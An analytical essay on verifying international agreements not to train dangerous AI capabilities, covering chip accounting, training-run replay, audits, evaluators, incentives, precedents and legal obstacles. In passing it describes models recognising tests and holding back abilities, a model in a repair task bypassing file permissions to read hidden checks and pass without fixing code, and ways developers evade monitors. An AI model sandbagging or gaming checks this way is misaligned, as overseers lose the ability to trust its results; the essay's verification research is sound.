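The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. It might cover claims about the properties of a training run, test results and the amount of computing power in use. None of these alone shows that a developer never trained a particular capability, so an inspector has to combine several of them. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) separates two checks that any such case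 needs. Auditors must confirm that the computing power they can see matches what the company declared, and that no other computing power exists. Without the second check, they could miss a whole training run on undeclared chips, even if they did the first perfectly.

### Declared runs and chip accounting

In the simplest method, developers declare their chips and training runs, and an auditor checks that the two are consistent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors verify it, and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

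For example, a site with 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 700,000 of these, the other 20,000 could supply about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP at half the chips' top speed. That is far below the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, but enough for a lot of fine-tuning.

Inspectors could begin counting chips now, by visiting data centres and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took external measurements of the electric current flowing into a chip, which didn't require the operator's cooperation. He recorded 23.4 hours of current and fitted a statistical model to the current drawn during permitted work, when the chip was either running a trained model or idle.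 A monitor based on this statistical model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. It also found all 188 episodes of training he hid among permitted work, usually within seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. An operator could also corrupt the monitor, without setting off any alarm, by secretly training a model while the inspectors were recording the permitted pattern.

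A larger problem for a non-development agreement is that Kimpson's permitted work included no training. A company that has agreed only not to train models to hack would still train models every day, and his experiment does not show how to tell programming exercises from intrusion exercises. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, distinguishes checking that chips only run permitted models from checking that training follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a run, and calls the second arguably more demanding. A rule about one capability is harder still to check, because the inspector has to look at what the model was trained to do.

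Compute accounting reveals how many chips a developer has, where they are and how busy they are. A state might consider this sensitive, but rivals would learn little about data or methods. The counting rules also need to be drafted carefully. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes. For instance, a drafter would have to decide whether the size of a training run includes the computing used to produce its practice material.

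### The Dean and Larsen scheme

The most detailed recent accounting proposal is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026). The paper proposes slowing AI progress by moving computing power from research to other uses, such as serving customers. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the result. The table shows the paper's example of a company that has not slowed down.

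| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answers through apps and paid services | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | Answers that the company later trains on, directly or in reworded form | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | Experiments, data preparation and training that improve the company's models | 64% |
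| Other research | Work with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

They also define a category for the company's internal use of its models, which includes tests, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The company would divide this work by whether it advances capabilities.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to game it. Two of their biggest worries are that a company could use outside computing power or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried hard to cheat. This is their own estimate, and only an audit of such a company could confirm it.

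An error of that size would be acceptable for their purpose. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from about two-thirds of computing power to 20 percent, and an auditor who is off by six points could tell the two apart. The same error would be far too large for checking a ban on one capability. If the error is a share of all computing power, a company with 500,000 chips could use 30,000 of them for undeclared work, which may be enough to train a frontier model.

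The categories do not match the ban either. Exercises in repairing software and attacking it both count as capabilities research, so a company could publish accurate shares for each category while breaking its promise. The random checks would rarely reveal this, because the company would describe perhaps thirty of its other research projects, chosen in proportion to the computing they use. A forbidden project that used 0.01 percent of that computing would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being chosen.

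The log behind the published shares is more useful than the shares themselves. For each research job, it would list the person responsible, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. For each use of a model, it would record whether the output feeds into training. An inspector could use the log to trace a training example back to its source, except where the company has promised a customer not to store conversations. An auditor with access to the log would learn almost everything about the company's research, far more than competitors could learn about its strategy from the published shares.

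### Hidden training and small runs

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The coalition would hope to replace some of that access with tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

Someone could try to get around the limit by spreading one training run over many small clusters connected by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments. It recommends also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this rule would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiply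 the number of sites needed by five.

Such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to maintain them. Inspectors might notice that chips were missing from the supply records, or find one site and trace its connections to others. Cloud companies may also be able to help. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that realistic monitoring by cloud providers would probably detect developers who split up their work to avoid regulation.

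These defences are aimed at somebody who trains a large model from the beginning. Adding a skill to an existing model takes much less computing. By the formula used earlier for training compute, fine-tuning a 50-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) = 9 × 10^19 FLOP

If this training counts as a separate run, it uses less than 1 percent of the 10^22 FLOP below which Scher and colleagues require neither approval nor monitoring. Sixteen H100s at half speed would finish it in about three hours. A small cluster that nobody has to register would be enough, so there would be no network of sites and no large gap in the chip accounts. Reinforcement learning on long hacking tasks would need more computation, because the model makes many attempts before each adjustment. Even so, chip accounting is much better at ruling out a secret frontier model than a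 secret addition to a permitted one.

### Replaying parts of a run

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between saves, and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each file. If anyone alters a file later, it will no longer match its fingerprint. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the declared training from the saved weights, and compares the result with the next saved version. If the difference is too large to be hardware noise, the record is false.

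The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false. Suppose the developer has divided a run into 1,000 intervals and the inspector replays 50, using about 5 percent of the original training compute. If ten intervals are false, the formula used earlier for repeated intrusion attempts gives the inspector about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is about 5 percent. A short burst of forbidden training could therefore easily go undetected unless the inspector has a reason to check that part of the run.

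Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the idea further in 2023, with a method for checking which data went into a model. The method relies partly on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it. An inspector can test whether a saved version of the model predicts the data that the developer claims to have used unusually well. If it does not, the developer may have listed harmless data in place of what it really used.

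Inspectors who replay the declared training run cannot tell whether the developer copied a saved version of the model and trained the copy elsewhere, because the record of the declared run would still be true. They also need to know which model the developer actually uses. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a prototype called FlashProve, which lets a customer verify that an answer came from a particular model without seeing its weights, but would not show that no second model existed. The check takes 17 seconds, but producing the proof took roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the prompt normally.

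Whoever replays a run needs the weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that all parties trust not to leak them, but admit that this is "a tall order". MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Devices on the network cables would record the evidence, and machines with no outside connection would later replay the work. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that such tools are not yet ready to deploy.

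### Audits of data and practice tasks

Auditors can also run the agreed filter over the training data, read a random sample of documents, and check how the software scores each practice task. Checking the scoring code is the best way to catch a developer that renames its practice tasks, because the code shows whether the model gets a reward for defeating a defence.

An audit misses any material that the developer leaves out of the declared collection, and it also depends heavily on judgement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will have great difficulty separating safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and much research is both. It suggests requiring companies to publish their safety research, so that they gain no advantage by disguising capabilities research as safety research. Publishing hacking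 exercises would backfire, because it would give everybody the material that the agreement is meant to keep scarce.

The volume of material is another obstacle. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An audit of a large training run would probably rely on AI in the same way.

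Companies guard their practice tasks closely because competitors could copy them. Exposure would be worse for a state, because the practice networks in a military laboratory may imitate particular foreign systems, and the tasks may contain software flaws that the state has not disclosed.

### Tests that can also train

A capability test can detect an ability wherever it came from, including an undeclared training run, as long as the tester has the right model. But a model's failure on the test is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because it may not have had the right tools, or may have recognised the test and held back. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for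 meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

To show convincingly that a model lacks an ability, a tester has to try hard to draw it out by switching off refusals, supplying good tools, allowing many attempts and perhaps training the model further. AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning models on the relevant tasks to expose deliberate underperformance, since a model that was hiding an ability should improve faster than one that has to learn it. Under an agreement not to train hacking abilities, however, this fine-tuning would itself be forbidden. If the model then succeeds, the tester may not know whether the training revealed the ability or created it, and a copy of the model that can break into networks now exists.

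The same tasks can be used for testing and for training. A developer needs a practice network with automatic scoring to measure a model's hacking ability, and needs the same thing to improve that ability through reinforcement learning. The only technical difference is whether software uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. The developer could also fine-tune the model directly on records of successful test attempts. A developer that tests thoroughly, as the agreement requires, could therefore breach it at any time with little extra work, and an inspector who found attack exercises on its computers would learn little from that alone about whether it had trained on them.

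The parties could reduce the problem by giving the hardest tests to an outside organisation, which would keep the tasks secret, report only the results, and delete the models' attempts and any fine-tuned copies. The draft clause would need an exception allowing that organisation to train models on intrusions for these tests. Keeping the tasks secret also prevents a developer from training on them by accident. But the developer's engineers would learn less about where a dangerous ability came from, and the outside organisation would become a new target for thieves because it would hold both attack exercises and powerful models.

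A tester that receives the weights could also leak them. Scher and Thiergart describe protected areas on chips where only code approved by both sides can run, so that the tester does not see the weights and the developer does not see the tasks. They doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The test result can also be a secret, because a government may not want its rivals to know how good its models are at hacking.

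### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can follow up on things missing from a formal declaration. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the evaluation. An inspector of a non-development agreement would want the same access.

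Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six evaluators to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control, including whether training encourages this. They do not plan to check whether OpenAI trained a particular capability.

The access is also limited. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to any employee who is not on an approved list. It also quotes a researcher's complaint that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. These restrictions would be serious for an inspector trying to find a hidden project, since the people who know about it may not be on the approved list.

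The evaluators' published reports may omit important evidence. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to explain how such gaps affect its conclusions. These terms are a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but a rival company or government would often have to accept the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

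### Whistleblowers

Employees can report a project that appears in no log. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and these methods can help check almost any kind of claim, from chip production to the choice of practice tasks. They work best against large operations. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 98 percent for 200 people but only about 10 percent for five, which might be enough people for a secret fine-tuning run.

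The chance also depends on what happens to people who speak up. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes signs of broad support in the next US Congress for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Staff at a military laboratory may face prison for disclosing the same facts, so a military exception weakens this method where inspectors would need it most. Employees may also reveal unrelated information, such as trade secrets, and some reports will be mistaken. A confidential channel to the inspectors would limit the damage better than leaving employees to contact a newspaper.

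### Inspecting a developer that declares no offensive cyber training

Suppose a company that makes a programming assistant has signed the draft clause on intrusions and declares that it has done no offensive cyber training. An inspector would ask for the following records.

| Record | What the inspector looks for |
|---|---|
| Register of owned and rented chips, with hours used | Hours that no declared job explains |
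| List of all training and fine-tuning runs, and the model each started from | Copies of a model that the company trained separately |
| Saved weights, code and data for selected intervals | Differences between the record and a replay |
| Training datasets and filter results | Attack programs and accounts of intrusions |
| Practice tasks with their scoring code | Rewards for getting past a defence |
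| The model's highest-scoring attempts | Intrusions in tasks meant for something else |
| Test logs | Attempts that reappear as training examples |
| Contracts for data, tasks and computing | Forbidden work by outsiders |
| Project plans, messages and interviews | What the staff intended, and what they knew |

The company would be in breach if it had set a task that rewards intrusions, fine-tuned a model on records of intrusions, or paid a contractor to do either. It would also be in breach if it kept a model above the threshold for more than thirty days after discovering that the model had crossed it. Unexplained chip-hours would justify further questions but would not prove a breach by themselves. The draft clause doesn't cover missing records. It should make record-keeping a separate duty, because otherwise a company that had breached the agreement would do better to lose its records than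 to hand them over.

Now suppose the company has trained its model to repair web applications. Each task contains a faulty program, and the model scores a point when the repaired version passes hidden checks. In the logs, the inspector sees the model searching the code for weak points, sending malformed input to the login page and crashing the program. After training, the model does slightly better on the intrusion test. This is ordinary debugging, which the clause permits, although it all resembles practice for an attack.

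In a few attempts, however, the model got around a file permission, read the hidden checks and wrote a program that passed them without repairing the fault. This is an intrusion under the draft definition because the model defeated a control meant to refuse it access. The training rewarded the intrusion, though the engineers never intended it to. Under the clause, they must withdraw the task as soon as they learn of the problem and return to an earlier version of the model. If they noticed in the second week but continued until the sixth, the run became a breach.

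The inspector could move the hidden checks to a separate machine that the model cannot reach, then repeat the tasks. If the model still scores about as well, most of its improvement came from learning to repair programs. The inspector would also check whether the company had given extra weight to the tasks where intrusions raised the model's score, and when its staff first discussed them.

The parties should agree in advance on how such an inquiry proceeds. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends studying typical false alarms beforehand and setting out increasing levels of disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. Here the company could first report how many tasks had rewarded an intrusion, then show the scoring code for those tasks. It would open its messages and allow a replay only if doubts remained. But the finding may depend on what an engineer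 understood on a particular day, which may not be clear from the records, so the agreement should also let the inspector report that the evidence is inconclusive. Even in a favourable report, the inspector could say only that they had found no forbidden training in the runs and records examined.

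## Getting developers and states to sign and to keep their word

An agreement can hold with imperfect inspection, as long as inspection makes cheating not worth the risk. The more a party could gain by training the capability, the better the inspection has to be.

### Why each side would rather train

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to train a dangerous capability. The table shows each developer's score for each outcome, and higher scores are better.

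| | B refrains | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A trains | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B refrains from training, A scores 4 by training and 3 by refraining. If B trains, A scores 1 by training and 0 by refraining. Training is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore train and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Dutch defence minister saw in military AI.

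Now suppose a party loses 4 points under the agreement if inspectors catch it training, which happens with probability p. A can then expect 4 − 4p from training if B refrains and 1 − 4p if B trains, compared with 3 and 0 from refraining. When p is above one quarter, refraining is better whatever the other side does. In general, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from cheating, which is 1 in this example.

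Some kinds of cheating would need very large penalties to deter. If the chance of detection is only about 10 percent, as in the earlier example of a secret fine-tuning run known to five people, the penalty would have to exceed 10, more than twice what the cheater could win. False alarms also raise the chance of detection, p, needed to deter cheating. If the penalty is 4 and inspectors wrongly punish an honest party with probability q, that party loses 4q on average, so p has to exceed q by more than one quarter.

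A party may also keep its word because it wants the agreement to survive. Suppose the parties face the same choice every year and give next year's score a weight of d compared with this year's. If one catches the other cheating, both train from then on. A party that refrains can expect a total of 3/(1 − d). One that cheats every year can expect a total of V, where:

V = 4 + d × [(1 − p) × V + p/(1 − d)]

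Refraining is at least as good when d × (1 + 2p) ≥ 1. If d is 0.9, a 6 percent chance of detection each year is enough without any other penalty. But this works only if the victim can still retaliate. A party that expected automated AI research to give it a permanent lead wouldn't care much about losing the agreement afterwards.

The scores can also be disputed. A developer that fears its own model might leak or escape could score training while its rival refrains at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to refrain as long as its rival did, so it would need evidence of the rival's restraint more than a threat of punishment. Some company leaders describe their position this way. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recalls that, at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an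 international agreement was feasible.

### Precedents from biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and in the same years expanded a secret weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many at an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

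Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons, and assumed it had only hidden them. The Soviet side therefore acted as though it were in the right-hand column of the table, where a party does better by training than by being the only one to refrain. Inspectors in both countries might have corrected that belief.

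The treaty lets a party withdraw with three months' notice, but Finke notes that no party ever has. A country that wanted the weapons could get them more easily by secretly violating the treaty than by openly withdrawing.

Hacking skill and automated research are much harder to give up than biological weapons because they are useful every day. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. However, a large training run is easier to find than a biological weapons programme, which can hide in an ordinary vaccine factory. This advantage doesn't extend to small fine-tuning runs.

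The second precedent is a pause in funding. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had money for such work to pause voluntarily. The New York Times reported that the pause halted 21 projects and that officials later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals before funding them. This procedure replaced a temporary ban with conditional permission, much like the if-then policies of AI companies. An executive order in May 2025 paused funding for dangerous virus research again.

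The government could stop this work quickly because it was paying for it. It did not need a treaty or inspectors, and because the pause named three viruses, it was fairly clear which projects to stop. But the pause did not bind laboratories with private or foreign funding. AI companies pay for their own training, so a government that wanted to copy this approach would have to use something else the companies need from it, such as contracts or permits for data centres.

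The call not to create mirror bacteria is the closest match to a non-development agreement, because it came before anyone had made them. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not stop them either, so mirror bacteria could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that they were safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. They thought success was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards mirror life and gave it up.

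Agreeing not to make mirror bacteria was easier because nobody was yet selling them. The limit was also clear. Researchers may still make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines, as long as they don't assemble a living cell, which nobody would do by accident. By contrast, a developer can end up with a hacking model by training a better programming assistant, and it would lose customers if it limited the assistant to prevent this. The call is also untested, because no laboratory has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium and declined to do so. For AI, it suggests that negotiators should start with capabilities that no company sells, such as pathogen design.

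### What companies and governments promised in 2026

None of the year's best-known promises permanently forbids anyone to train a named capability.

| Date | Promise or action | Does it forbid training? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause alone | No, it removes a limit |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses some work on its most capable models | For a time, at one company |
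| 12 September | Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing AI | No |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce a dialogue | No |
| 29 September | White House Accord | No |
| November | Anthropic delays its next large training run | For a time, at one company |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | No, but it asks for a law under which officials could |
| 4 December | Dumfries House Principles | No, they leave red lines to an international agreement |

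Anthropic's change in February fits the example above. A company that pauses alone risks the worst score in that example, so a promise to pause alone is hard to keep once rivals are close behind.

Both leading companies have since paused some work anyway. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for its upcoming products for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

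Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei, its chief executive, says the company will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. He said no incident prompted the delay, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

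These pauses show that a company can stop a run even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep a promise to others. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products during this period, including two new models on 9 November.

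Spending commitments make a long pause harder. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That averages about $1 billion a week. A pause in training wouldn't waste all of that money, because the company could still use the chips to serve customers, but investors will expect better models in return.

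Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, firms in democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and democracies would then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) stresses that Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Amodei compared a possible speed limit on self-improving AI with the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, but he did not propose freezing training. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, he wants development to continue, with tests and safeguards before models cross certain levels of capability, and thinks one or two extra years could be especially valuable.

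Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the five principles for legislation that the second essay proposes. They include mandatory risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, independent testing, and evaluators inside the company. Officials could block the training or release of a model that fails the safety standard for its level of capability. This if-then commitment, with the force of law, would be stronger than the company policies because the developer would no longer judge its own safeguards. However, a developer that met the standard could still train the capability.

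Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The rule limits the use of a finished model and exempts safety research, so its effect depends heavily on where the company draws the line between safety and capabilities work. In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. A negotiator would need to know that to tell whether a company fears its rivals or wants the capability regardless of what they do.

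The White House Accord of 29 September calls for six AI and chip companies to have internal controls, teams that check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The controls apply during training, but they are meant to track how a model behaves and keep it out of systems it shouldn't enter. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and President Trump described it as "morally binding".

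Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue with China on advanced AI. The next exchange was due by November. These arrangements set no limits on training. The channel could still help an agreement later, because a government that can ask about a suspicious event may be less likely to assume the worst.

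The ten Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched on 4 December, come closest to naming forbidden capabilities. They say that red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement, and that anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable. A developer with safeguards could still build such capabilities. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the text. None of the companies has formally signed it, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), and the text has no enforcement or reporting rules. Its stated aim, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), is to frame human values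 and limits, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that leaders of the G20 group of large economies will ratify a global AI agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, when Britain chairs the group. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the plan as a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could start without every major power, but any that stayed out would remain free to train dangerous capabilities.

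### Antitrust law

Companies that agree among themselves not to train a capability are competitors agreeing to limit what they sell. American antitrust law forbids many agreements of this kind, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Four subscribers to AI services filed such a suit in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, and they want to represent paying users nationwide. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories said competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone.

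Public agreement with an essay is thin evidence of a binding deal, and a signed non-development agreement would give plaintiffs much better evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, so these options might be safe.

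Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have to show that their agreement is different, for example because it covers one hazardous capability and leaves them free to compete on everything else.

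Antitrust officials also have reason to distrust promises to hold back a technology. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss certain safety questions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that they didn't need to wait for one. AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether a joint slowdown counts as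 ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

Several current and former officials think existing antitrust law already allows cooperation on safety, but their assurances may not extend to a ban on training. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats a useful model for technical warnings, but says it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. It advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly and to keep making their own decisions. Signatories to a non-development agreement could still set their own prices, choose their own customers and plan their own schedules, and could send sensitive records to the inspector instead of to each other. They could not decide independently whether to develop the banned capability, because the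 purpose of the agreement is to give up that decision.

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. A favourable letter would state only the department's own intentions, so private plaintiffs could still sue. Companies would be more secure if Congress passed an antitrust exemption or banned the training directly. Tam, in *United States*, lists several bipartisan bills that would require audits or allow officials to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

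### Free-speech limits on a ban

A law would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits how the government can restrict speech. Private agreements don't raise this issue because the amendment doesn't bind companies.

Developers might argue that the First Amendment protects training a model because training gathers and produces information. The Supreme Court said in a 2011 case on pharmacy records that creating and spreading information is speech. Federal appeals courts have also treated computer code as expression, although code also makes machines do things. No court appears to have decided whether training is protected.

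The legal risk depends on how lawmakers write the rule. A ban on training with particular documents, such as accounts of intrusions or papers on virology, singles out speech by its subject. Courts usually strike down such laws unless the government shows that they serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A cap on computing power applies to every subject, so it should be easier to defend. The narrow ban on documents may therefore be more vulnerable in court, even though it does the least damage to useful AI. A ban on practice tasks that reward a model for breaking into computers probably falls in between, because it restricts what a model learns to do more than what people read or write.

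The government sometimes wins these cases. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving designated terrorist groups training or expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Even a ban that courts uphold can fail if people it doesn't bind publish the same information.

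Lawmakers can lower the risk by attaching conditions to benefits, as they did with virus research. For example, a government might buy AI only from companies that have given up a capability, although courts also limit some such conditions.

### Countries and companies that stay outside

An outsider can reduce the value of an agreement without making it worthless. In the example of the two developers, suppose a third has a probability u of training the capability, whatever the other two do. If it does, parties that refrained score 0. If both parties train, they still score 1 each, whether or not the third does. Refraining together is then worth 3 × (1 − u) to each party on average, which is more than 1 as long as u is below two-thirds. Signatories should therefore be willing to accept some risk from outsiders. The score of 0 may be too low if the outsider is weak, because the signatories could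 still be left with something.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have tested weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The treaty still has about 190 parties, and most of them have never tried to build a bomb. But building nuclear weapons takes years and large factories, which gives the other parties time to react, while a company outside an AI agreement might need only a strong open-weight model and a set of practice tasks to train a dangerous capability.

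Drafters could make the agreement take effect only once enough parties have joined. Requiring everyone to join gives each party a veto. The treaty banning nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, has still not taken effect because 44 listed states must all join and some have refused. Anthropic earlier made a slowdown pledge that depended on every rival doing the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The Paris Agreement on climate change needed only 55 countries that together produced 55 percent of global emissions. An AI agreement could set its threshold as a share of the world's advanced chips, and perhaps also require both the United States and China to join.

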